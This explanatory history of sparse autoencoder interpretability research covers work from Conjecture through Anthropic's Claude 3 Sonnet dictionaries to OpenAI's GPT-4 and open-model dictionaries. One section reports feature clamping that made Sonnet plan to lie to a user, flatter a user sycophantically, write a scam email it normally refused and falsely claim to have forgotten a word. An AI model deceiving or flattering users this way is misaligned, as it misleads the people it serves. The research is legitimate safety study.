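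Anthropic trained its autoencoders on far more data than Huben's team, which by his account used 10 million activations, about one eight-hundredth of Anthropic's total. Activations from Pythia-70M's residual stream and from Anthropic's MLP layer both contain 512 numbers, but Anthropic's main dictionary was four times as large as the main one for Pythia-70M. Training it therefore took roughly 3,000 times as much computation, or 1,000 times if the Pythia autoencoder went through its data three times. Even so, Neel Nanda's replication showed that researchers outside Anthropic could do this kind of training.

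Similar features appeared in both studies, although they came from different kinds of layer. Bricken and colleagues found features for German text and for title case that resembled those Logan Riggs Smith had reported from a Pythia residual stream. Both models were trained on the Pile, and this shared text may explain part of the match.

The Anthropic paper also offered an explanation for the many features that Riggs Smith, one of the outside researchers, had found to respond to a single token wherever it occurs. Anthropic's small dictionaries contained such features too, including one for the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". These seemed unnecessary because a model can learn what usually follows a given token without using its MLP layer. In a larger dictionary, the "P" feature split into many features, which responded to "P" in different contexts and had different effects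 on the next token. A single-token feature may therefore be a rough summary that a dictionary produces when it is too small to separate the contexts.

The teams may have disagreed partly because they studied different layers. Cunningham and colleagues had trouble with the shared matrix and with dead features mainly on MLP layers, which Anthropic studied, so Anthropic needed separate matrices and resampling more.

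Neither team found a reliable sign that a dictionary was the right size for a real language model. They looked for one in different ways, so their two failures together are stronger evidence than either alone.

### Contact between the teams

The two teams were in contact long before they published their 2023 results. The connection began in September 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Conjecture named as the reason for its own experiments. Conjecture published its report that December and thanked Trenton Bricken for comments.

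*Trenton Bricken CV* lists him as a visiting researcher at the Redwood Theoretical Neuroscience Institute in Berkeley from September 2022 to January 2023, during his PhD at Harvard and before he joined Anthropic. He worked there with Bruno Olshausen, the co-inventor of sparse coding, and the two co-wrote a paper on how training with noise produces sparse representations. Conjecture's researchers had also tried training with noise, so they had learned from Bricken as well.

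In January 2023, within about a month of commenting on Conjecture's report on superposition, Bricken joined Anthropic as a resident to work on the same problem using sparse coding. According to the contributions statement in the October paper, Bricken was the first there to implement sparse autoencoders and argue for them.

Anthropic's researchers were still undecided in May. They had begun dictionary learning with a model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because they expected it to be easier than a language model. In their May update, they thanked Sharkey and his colleagues for "helpful comments" and used Conjecture's measure, the MMCS, to check the results they had obtained on artificial data with a more traditional form of dictionary learning.

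When the independent group published its replication of Conjecture's experiments on 2 June, it mentioned that Bricken had already replicated them at Anthropic. Cunningham and Riggs Smith therefore knew, more than three months before their paper came out, that someone at Anthropic was trying the same method. Anthropic's researchers could also follow the independent group's progress. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* appeared on 17 July, eleven weeks before Anthropic's paper, with scored results on Pythia-70M.

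The teams also commented on each other's drafts. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote Anthropic's May update and later rated its features, gave feedback on earlier versions of the Pythia paper. Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Huben and Ewart commented on Anthropic's paper, as did Olshausen. Three OpenAI researchers, Steven Bills, William Saunders and Dan Mossing, advised both teams. The acknowledgements don't date these exchanges, so it is unclear whether they changed either team's experiments.

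### Who credited whom

Anthropic's paper states that Sharkey and his colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". It describes the Cunningham team's work as a parallel investigation motivated by *Toy Models of Superposition*. Cunningham and colleagues name the Conjecture report as their motivation. The two accounts are compatible, because Conjecture was responding to *Toy Models*, but Anthropic's puts more emphasis on the company's own earlier paper.

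Huben wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but that he didn't know "how directly Anthropic was inspired by that post". Anthropic's researchers knew Conjecture's report well, had discussed the subject with its authors and had adopted its measure. The person who argued for sparse autoencoders at Anthropic had commented on the report before publication. But Bricken had already worked on sparse representations with Olshausen, and might have tried a sparse autoencoder without the report.

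In a later discussion of the Conjecture report, one reader seemed to treat both that report and the Pythia paper as reproductions of Anthropic's results, although Anthropic's paper came out after both. Sharkey pointed out that the dates and contents did not fit this description, and the reader agreed.

### Theories of multiple discovery

Sociologists call a discovery that several people make separately a multiple, and one made only once a singleton. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives the telephone as an example of a multiple, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents at nearly the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, drew on a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend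 on any one inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, singletons, or discoveries made only once, need explaining, and the usual explanation is that one person's success stopped others from finishing. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes Merton as arguing, in part, that scientists care a great deal about being first, which suggests that they expect someone else to make the discovery if they do not.

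Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He found that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been discovered repeatedly, by historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

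Sparse autoencoders seem to meet both conditions. The tools existed by 2021, when Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer. Conjecture's test came more than a year later, but only about three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggests that researchers' attention had been the missing condition.

Critics object that many supposed multiple discoveries were neither independent nor identical. Two inventors may have read the same sources or heard about each other's progress, and one name can cover quite different devices. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the critics' view that, on close inspection, some discoveries fit the theory more easily than others, and that the theory does not account for singletons, which are discoveries made only once. Merton answered that singletons are multiple discoveries that someone cut short, but this is hard to test because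 nobody can observe a discovery that never took place.

### How independent were the two results?

The two 2023 papers were not fully independent. Both teams had studied the Conjecture report, each knew what the other was doing, and they shared advisers.

A common cause is more plausible. Two teams could both have read *Toy Models of Superposition* and separately solved the problem it described in the same way. This partly explains what happened at Anthropic, whose researchers had listed sparse coding among their strategies in September 2022 and would probably have tried some kind of dictionary learning even if Conjecture had published nothing. It does not explain the Pythia paper, which started from Conjecture's method as well as the problem Anthropic had described.

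Both teams started from Conjecture's method, and the record suggests that they then developed it in parallel. The table shows that they made different choices about whether the encoder and decoder should share a matrix and what to do about dead features. If one team had copied the other, these choices would probably have matched.

The two papers are weak evidence that the discovery was inevitable, since both trace back to the same report, but they are much better evidence that the method works. The teams studied different models and different kinds of layer, and compared their features with different alternatives. An error in one team's code could not have produced the other team's results.

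The two results could still share some errors, because both teams used an L1 penalty and versions of OpenAI's scoring procedure. Agreement between the papers cannot rule out problems caused by the penalty or the scoring. Studies that used other methods are more useful for detecting such problems, and one appeared the same month as Anthropic's paper.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, pursued the same goal without a sparse autoencoder, and described the other two papers as concurrent work. Their method gives a layer a long list of vectors, called codes. For each activation *a*, it finds the *k* codes that point most nearly in the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, and replaces the activation with their sum:

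a → c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

A code is either on or off, whereas a feature in a sparse autoencoder can have any positive strength. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the activation (−1.2, 1.6) has a cosine similarity of −0.6 with the direction for academic citations, 1 with HTTP requests and −0.28 with Korean text. If these directions are the codes and *k* is 1, the method correctly selects HTTP requests but passes on (−0.6, 0.8), which omits the feature's strength of 2.

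A model has to adapt to this loss of information, so Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model and its codes together, combining the usual language-model loss with a penalty for poor reconstruction. The model performed much worse when they trained only the codes and left the rest unchanged. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model as it is, a codebook changes the model to make it easier to describe, which is closer to the hybrid strategy Anthropic had proposed in 2022.

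The first test used artificial data with known features. The researchers created a system with 100 states, each leading to ten others with equal probability, and wrote each state as a two-digit number. They trained a small transformer to predict the digits one at a time. Its MLP layers had codes for particular states and for particular digits following a state. There were 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit following it, far more than the 128 neurons the paper reports for each layer.

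The codes also identified states more accurately than neurons did. Their precision, the share of activations that were correct, averaged 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons when the researchers set the neurons' thresholds to find the same share of cases. When the researchers replaced the codes in the MLP layers with those for another state, the model's predictions moved almost entirely to that state, so the model was using the codes.

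The version the researchers analysed, with only one active code at a time in each codebook, was easier to interpret but performed worse. Only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the model without codebooks. Allowing 128 active codes raised the figure to 95.8%, but having so many active at once makes the model's internal state harder to read.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters, the same size as the larger Pythia model. They looked for codes that were active throughout texts on one topic, then switched those codes on while the model was writing. The share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95% when football codes replaced all the active codes in the codebooks where they occurred. This version had codebooks only in its attention layers, and its loss was 2.74, compared with 2.41 for the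 same model without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so adding the codebooks worsened performance about as much as making the model less than half the size.

The results support the view that models represent more properties than they have neurons, and that researchers can use those properties to control a model's output. They do not confirm individual features from the other two papers, because fine-tuning may have changed the model's representations.

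The codebook study used its own method, so in that respect it was more independent than the other two. It was still a response to the problem in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which makes it a good example of a common cause. It also had a personal link to Anthropic through Alex Tamkin, who did the work at Stanford but had moved to Anthropic by the time it was published. He co-wrote the company's October paper with 23 others. That paper lists his contributions under general support, such as infrastructure, labelling features and comments on the draft, and does not credit him with developing the autoencoder.

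### What Sharkey's estimate means

After both 2023 papers had appeared, Sharkey estimated that the Conjecture report had probably sped up research on superposition by 0.1 to 4 months, which pleased him. Conjecture had been criticized for its policy of publishing quick, rough results, and he thought the two teams' work partly justified it.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from three days to four months, a factor of 40. Sharkey had written the report and supervised the Pythia paper, so he knew the work in detail but also had a reason to value the report highly. More fundamentally, the estimate depends on what would have happened if Conjecture had published nothing, which no one can observe.

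One reason to favour the lower end is that Anthropic had already identified sparse coding as a strategy, and in January 2023 it took on a researcher with relevant experience. Another is that its team had the time and computing power to try several methods. But in May the team still found sparse autoencoders difficult to train. Without Conjecture's evidence that the autoencoders could recover known features, it might have spent several more months on other approaches.

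A delay of four months, the upper end of Sharkey's own estimate, would have moved the two papers only to January and February 2024. By that estimate, someone would soon have found these features anyway, much as Ogburn and Thomas would have expected.

However, Sharkey's estimate covers only the speed of the research, and the report may have had a larger effect on who did it. Suppose that without the report, Anthropic had published a month later, on 4 November 2023, and Cunningham's team had never started. The first paper would have appeared 50 days later than it did, or about 1.6 months, which is well within Sharkey's range. But it would have come from an AI company and covered only a one-layer model, and nobody outside the company would have tested the method on Pythia. Sharkey's estimate would be almost the same if both papers had instead appeared seven weeks late.

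## May 2024: features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that much of mechanistic interpretability would depend on solving a hard engineering and scaling problem, "which frontier AI labs have significant expertise in". They were hopeful that sparse autoencoders would work on the largest models, partly because the Pythia study had succeeded on models bigger than their own. But they also expected many features of a large model to be very rare. An autoencoder might have to process a substantial part of the model's training text to learn them, and nobody knew how quickly the necessary data and dictionary size would grow.

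Anthropic published its test of this forecast on 21 May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized production model, released that March.

### A nearly unchanged method

The autoencoder still had one hidden layer, a ReLU and an L1 penalty. In an April 2024 update, Anthropic listed what had changed since October and singled out a new form of the penalty as the most important improvement:

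L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of feature *i*'s direction vector. The 2023 teams had fixed every length at one so that training could not lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. The new version prevents this without fixing the lengths, because a feature with activation 2 and length 1 incurs the same penalty, 2λ, as one with activation 1 and length 2.

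The team also rescaled the language model's activations so that a given λ would have the same effect for models of different sizes, and raised λ gradually from zero during the first 5% of training. Large dictionaries trained with the October settings had often contained many dead or nearly identical features. The new settings let the team train dictionaries of several million features without these problems.

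The bigger change was the move from an MLP layer, which Anthropic's October paper had studied, to the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training a sparse autoencoder on it takes less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

They also hoped to avoid part of what they call cross-layer superposition. Nothing in training ties a feature to a particular layer, so several layers may each compute part of it. The residual stream is a running total, so at any given point it combines the parts computed by earlier layers but not those computed by later ones.

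### Three dictionaries

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 33,554,432 |
| Dead features | 2% | 35% | 65% |
| Working features (approximate) | 1 million | 2.7 million | 12 million |

For all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working features. The team had kept dead features below 1% in earlier work, but did not manage this in the larger dictionaries for Sonnet.

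Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, noted that 300 active features was well above the rule of thumb of 20 to 100. Anthropic's four-layer test model had averaged about 33 with the same λ and a dictionary of 131,072 features. A larger model may need more features to describe each token. Another researcher, Joseph Bloom, suggested in reply that many of the weak activations might contribute little to the reconstruction.

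### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts the results of larger ones. The compute needed to train a sparse autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The same amount of compute can therefore train an autoencoder with many features for a few steps or one with fewer features for more steps.

Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations of feature count and training steps and recorded which gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws, and the number of features grew somewhat faster. If the best number of features grew as compute to the power of 0.6, for example, then multiplying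 compute by 100 would multiply the best number of features by about 16 and the best number of steps by about 6.

The team used this analysis to choose how long to train the largest dictionary and extrapolated a similar trend to set the learning rate. Anthropic had first tried the approach on the four-layer transformer and recommended it to other groups because it reduces the risk of wasting an expensive run.

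These laws predict the loss, which is only a stand-in for interpretability. The team had found that low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable features when λ was 5, but had little confidence that loss was the best measure. In the April update, they also warned that the connection between loss and usefulness might not hold in large enough dictionaries.

### Clamping

To test whether a feature affects Sonnet's behaviour, the researchers held its activation at a chosen value, which they call clamping. The procedure is:

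1. Run the model as far as the middle layer and record the activation at each token.
2. Pass the activation through the autoencoder, which gives the feature activations and a reconstruction. Save the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.
3. Replace the chosen feature's activation with a fixed value *c*, leave the other features as they are, and compute the reconstruction again.
4. Add back the saved part and let the remaining layers process the result.

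The outcome is the same as adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the original activation:

a′ = a + (c − f)d

The Pythia experiment on pairs of sentences used the same kind of edit, but took its values from a second sentence. Templeton and colleagues set the feature to one fixed value at every token, expressed as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the training data. If that maximum is 4 and the feature is currently at 1, clamping it to ten times its maximum adds 39 times the feature's direction. The value can be negative, although the encoder never produces negative activations.

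Templeton and colleagues reported that interesting effects usually required clamping a feature to values outside the range it reaches on real text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspected that extreme values are needed because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, while clamping changes only one.

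Clamping is therefore good evidence that a direction can control the output, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths. In an experiment closer to normal conditions, reported in Anthropic's April update, Jack Lindsey took features already active in the four-layer transformer and either doubled their activations or set them to zero. The preliminary results showed that the model was more sensitive to these changes than expected by chance.

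### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the team tested, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

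When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They had interpreted the feature from texts that activated it and then tested that interpretation on a prompt that did not activate it, so the experiment was a real check.

To measure how reliably a feature's activation indicates its supposed subject, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clear match. The strongest activations all fitted the interpretation well, but weaker activations received lower ratings. The team had chosen these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings are not representative of features in general.

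It was harder to measure how often a feature is active when its subject is present. That requires an unbiased sample of text about the subject, and the feature may represent something narrower than its name suggests.

### Features for code errors and addition

The researchers used code to test more abstract features, because it is usually clear whether code contains an error. One feature in the smallest dictionary was active on a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to the misspelling in an English sentence. Division by zero and invalid inputs activated it too, so it represents more than misspellings in code.

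The team then clamped the feature in both directions:

- At three times its maximum, Sonnet responded to a correct program with an invented error message.
- At −5 times its maximum, it ignored a real error and gave the output that the program would have produced without it.
- At the same negative value, with a marker for a new line of code added to the prompt, it rewrote the program correctly.

The last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. The researchers also suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

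Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was also active on a function that did no addition itself but called another function that did. When the team clamped the feature to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

### Intermediate steps

The researchers also looked for features that Sonnet uses in the intermediate steps of reaching an answer. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct answer, Sacramento, requires the model to connect Bryant with Los Angeles and Los Angeles with California.

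Removing each active feature in turn would show which ones matter, but it takes a separate run for every feature. A quicker method, called attribution, estimates the effect from a single gradient calculation:

effect ≈ f(g · d)

Here *g* measures how a small change in the activation would affect Sonnet's preference for Sacramento over Albany, the most likely alternative. If a feature has activation 3 and g · d is 0.2, removing the feature should reduce that preference by about 0.6.

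The five features whose removal had the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a search based on activation alone would probably have missed it. Across this example and a simpler one about emotions, the estimates correlated with the real effects of removal at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activation strength.

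When the researchers asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered but the California feature had little effect, as expected if the model reasons through these steps. But the researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found only features related to the input or the output.

### Comparison with neurons

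Because the residual stream contains the output of all earlier MLP layers, a feature there might just copy one earlier neuron, which would make the autoencoder unnecessary. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary and calculated each feature's correlation with every neuron in every earlier layer. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

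Robert Huben, who co-wrote the Pythia paper, questioned this interpretation in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, because a correlation of 0.3 is very high compared with what chance would produce. With 100,000 tokens, the correlation between two unrelated variables is typically only about 0.003 away from zero. Even the best match among 240,000 random neurons would rarely exceed 0.02, which Huben confirmed in a simulation.

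Many neurons and features respond to the same broad kinds of text, so their correlations should be well above those of random numbers. But a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a feature's activation, too little to replace the feature. When the researchers examined the best-matching neurons, they found almost no resemblance in meaning between those neurons and the features.

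Anthropic's researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to describe each one and predict its activations. The features scored significantly higher on average. Because this sample was random, it is better evidence about typical features than the Golden Gate Bridge or code-error examples.

### What the dictionaries missed

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The team could find features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, so the dictionary did not separately represent some information the model had learned.

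Hoagy Cunningham, who had moved to Anthropic after leading the Pythia study, studied such gaps. He gave Sonnet a prompt that named a concept and selected the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet described each feature, and a person judged whether the description specifically included the concept. A feature described as representing physicists of the mid-20th century would not count as a feature for Richard Feynman, but it would barely qualify if the description added "especially Richard Feynman".

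This analysis covered chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones often did not. For each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of working features).

With 12 million working features, that is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once per billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features.

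The researchers also reasoned that if each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in training, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute depends on both, so it would grow with the square of the number of features. Increasing the working features about 83-fold, from 12 million to a billion, would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute, even if the share of dead features did not rise.

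A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state could together identify New York City. Larger dictionaries also divide existing features more finely, as in the one-layer model. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven.

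### Deception, secrecy and dangerous content

Templeton and colleagues found many features related to possible harms from AI, including biological weapons, manipulation, sudden betrayal and hiding one's strength until the right moment. They clamped several of them:

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Reserved too little memory for a text and failed to release it afterwards |
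| Secrecy | 5 | Planned to lie to the user while reasoning in a scratchpad |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called the user a genius for claiming to have invented a well-known saying |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1 million, which it normally refused to do |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of itself |

Clamping could also make Sonnet more honest. When a user asked it to forget a word, it normally claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot erase part of a conversation in this way. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the team clamped that feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

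The researchers warned against reading too much into these features. They expected Sonnet to represent betrayal and killer robots because its training data included many stories about them. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. A feature for dangerous AI could also be active for an innocent reason, such as when Sonnet generates a reply saying that its training made it harmless.

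The team also said that none of their results showed that a feature was useful for safety. They thought the more important question was when the features become active, for example while a user is trying to get around a model's safeguards. The autoencoders' training text included no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with customers. The features still worked on such conversations, but the team wanted future training data to include them.

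### Comparison with few-shot steering vectors

Researchers can steer a model without a sparse autoencoder. They take a few texts that involve a concept and a few that do not, subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues compared this approach with clamping in seven cases, using only one or two examples of each kind:

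| Result | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Both methods worked about equally well | Gender bias, agreement |
| Only clamping worked | Secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI, making methamphetamine |

The comparison favoured clamping because the team included only cases where clamping was already known to work. They also judged the results by eye while adjusting the strength of each vector by hand. The researchers acknowledged that the simpler vectors might have done as well or better with more examples. They thought the main advantage of a dictionary was that it could reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as the inner conflict before Sonnet's false claim to have forgotten a word.

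### Huben's objections

Huben welcomed the result but thought that names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gave a false sense of security. He compared that name to calling water "the drowning liquid". From Anthropic's chart, he estimated that at least 90% of the feature's activations were weak, and that in a typical case the text had nothing to do with the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues had already responded to part of this objection. They argued that strong activations affect the model most, and that setting weak ones to zero can make features more specific without much loss of accuracy. This is a reasonable defence of steering, which uses very strong activations.

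It is less helpful for monitoring. Suppose a code-error feature is active on 1,000 tokens, strongly on 100 that contain errors and weakly on 900 that mostly do not. If any activation triggers an alarm, most alarms will be false. A higher threshold removes the false alarms but also misses any real errors among the weak activations. Burget looked at the same charts and thought only activations above roughly 0.3 or 0.4 were trustworthy, which would exclude most activations.

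Huben's other main concern was whether researchers could find a feature they had chosen in advance. Finding millions of interpretable features doesn't guarantee finding the one a safety test needs. He took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest dictionary and looked for similar ones in its list from the largest. He found matches for only seven.

That count probably exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic listed only some of the features. The largest dictionary may well have a feature for political revolution, for example, that nobody listed. The missing London boroughs are stronger evidence for Huben's point, since the team searched for them.

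### Cost and evaluation

Anthropic's researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding them all in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had taken. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Conjecture had given a similar warning in 2022 on weak evidence, and Anthropic's experience with a production model made it much more credible.

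They also still had no direct way to tell whether a dictionary was good. Nobody knows the right balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither quantity measures whether the features match the ones the model uses. Burget concluded that Anthropic had mostly scaled up existing techniques, that this had worked well, and that all the old problems remained.

### What came from inside and outside Anthropic

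The work needed Sonnet's activations, which only Anthropic's staff could record. A large open-weight model would have been enough to test whether the method scales, as later dictionaries for such models showed. But studying a closed model's features, such as those connected to its refusals or its role as an assistant, requires access to that model.

It also took a lot of engineering. An autoencoder can learn false patterns from the order of its training data, so the team has to shuffle the activations. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* reports that the team already had 100 terabytes of activations while working on the October 2023 paper, and that shuffling them took days. The team solved this by dividing the data into smaller parts, mixing them across many files and repeating until each part fitted in one machine's memory. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes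 and each pass makes the parts 100 times smaller, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte.

Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members in April, when the company estimated that there were about 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. By May the team had 18. Other teams had trained Sonnet and maintained the computing cluster. This concentration of people and hardware supports the October forecast. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on the paper, called scaling the "one weird trick" of AI labs.

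The ideas were less exclusive. Huben considered the autoencoder almost identical, apart from the size of the dictionary, to those both teams had used eight months earlier. Anthropic had also hired some of the outside researchers whose expertise it used. Cunningham, whose Pythia paper with colleagues had mainly studied the residual stream, tested with Templeton's help whether dictionary learning would work there for Sonnet's architecture. Alex Tamkin, who had led the codebook study at Stanford, helped find the safety-related features.

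Anthropic also learned from outside researchers. Neel Nanda's replication had drawn attention to a cluster of rare, uninterpretable features, which Anthropic investigated in its February 2024 update because such features were an obstacle to larger dictionaries. In the same update, Anthropic welcomed a method by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey that corrects shrinkage by retraining some of the autoencoder's parameters without the sparsity penalty. Anthropic had itself tried a penalty that stops growing for strong activations, which improved reconstruction but made the features harder to interpret. The Sonnet autoencoders used neither method and still had shrinkage.

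Templeton and colleagues withheld Sonnet's size and left the units off some charts for safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the expansion factors or compare the cost of the dictionaries with that of training Sonnet. If Sonnet's residual stream had about 12,000 dimensions, like that of OpenAI's GPT-3, the factors would range from about 83 to 2,800. Huben was confident only that the smallest factor was at least 30, while most of his own team's work used a factor of 2.

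He also proposed testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature by finding every occurrence of the bridge's name in a large collection of text and checking how often the feature is active there. Anyone could do the search, but only Anthropic could read Sonnet's activations on the results.

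## 2024 to 2026: large dictionaries for open models

Researchers outside Anthropic who wanted to repeat the Sonnet experiments had to use a different model. OpenAI could study its own closed models, but most other researchers needed a model with public weights. Within weeks, OpenAI reported training a dictionary of similar size. Researchers using open models took about four months to match the steering results and much longer to match some of the other results.

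### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

On 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's paper, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. About 15 million of the features were working, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

Sixteen days is too short for such a project, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. They were also in contact. The OpenAI team thanks Bricken, Templeton, Cunningham, Riggs Smith and Sharkey for feedback or discussions, and cites Anthropic's April 2024 update and the Sonnet paper.

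The OpenAI researchers compared their TopK rule with other designs at equal sparsity. TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than an L1 penalty, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. It was about as good as the gated design, which decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

A disadvantage of TopK is that it gives every token exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated the context. A poor choice of *k* can also greatly reduce the number of features it recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them when *k* was 20 but only 23.4% when *k* was 50.

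Gao and colleagues used two measures of how much of GPT-4 their dictionary captured. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the measure in Anthropic's 2023 paper, which uses activations of zero as the baseline. But when they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, which gives a much better idea of how much the dictionary missed.

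Recovering the rest would be expensive. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. If compute is proportional to features multiplied by tokens, ten times as many features require

10 × 10^0.65 ≈ 45

times as much compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. At this rate, going from 16 million to one billion would take about 900 times as much compute. The real figure could be higher, because the researchers expected the trend to break down eventually. If it continued, each feature would end up with almost no examples to learn from.

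The team also tested the features, mostly in GPT-2 Small. For each of 61 classification tasks, they looked for the single feature that worked best, and larger dictionaries generally did better. They also removed features one at a time. Removing a feature changed the model's predictions for the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for removing a coordinate of the residual stream.

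The researchers found another weakness in automated interpretability scores. One feature was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" scored well. They expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grew and features became more specific. Many of the GPT-4 features still responded to unrelated things.

OpenAI released its code, a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, and a website showing texts that activate features of GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. It did not release the GPT-4 dictionary, so outsiders could read examples for a GPT-4 feature but could not test the feature on new text or use it for steering. Both would also have required access to GPT-4's activations.

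### Dictionaries that anyone can download

GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters. Joseph Bloom had released dictionaries for every layer of its residual stream earlier in 2024, before OpenAI published its own dictionaries for the model.

Google DeepMind published a much larger collection, Gemma Scope, in August 2024. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale open collection of sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope covers Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention layers and the MLP layers. It also includes transcoders, which model an MLP layer's computation by predicting its output from its input.

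In October 2024, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in China released Llama Scope, a set of 256 autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The set covers four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with two dictionary sizes for each position, and has about 21 million features in total. The team later added a dictionary for a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates this dictionary to February 2025.

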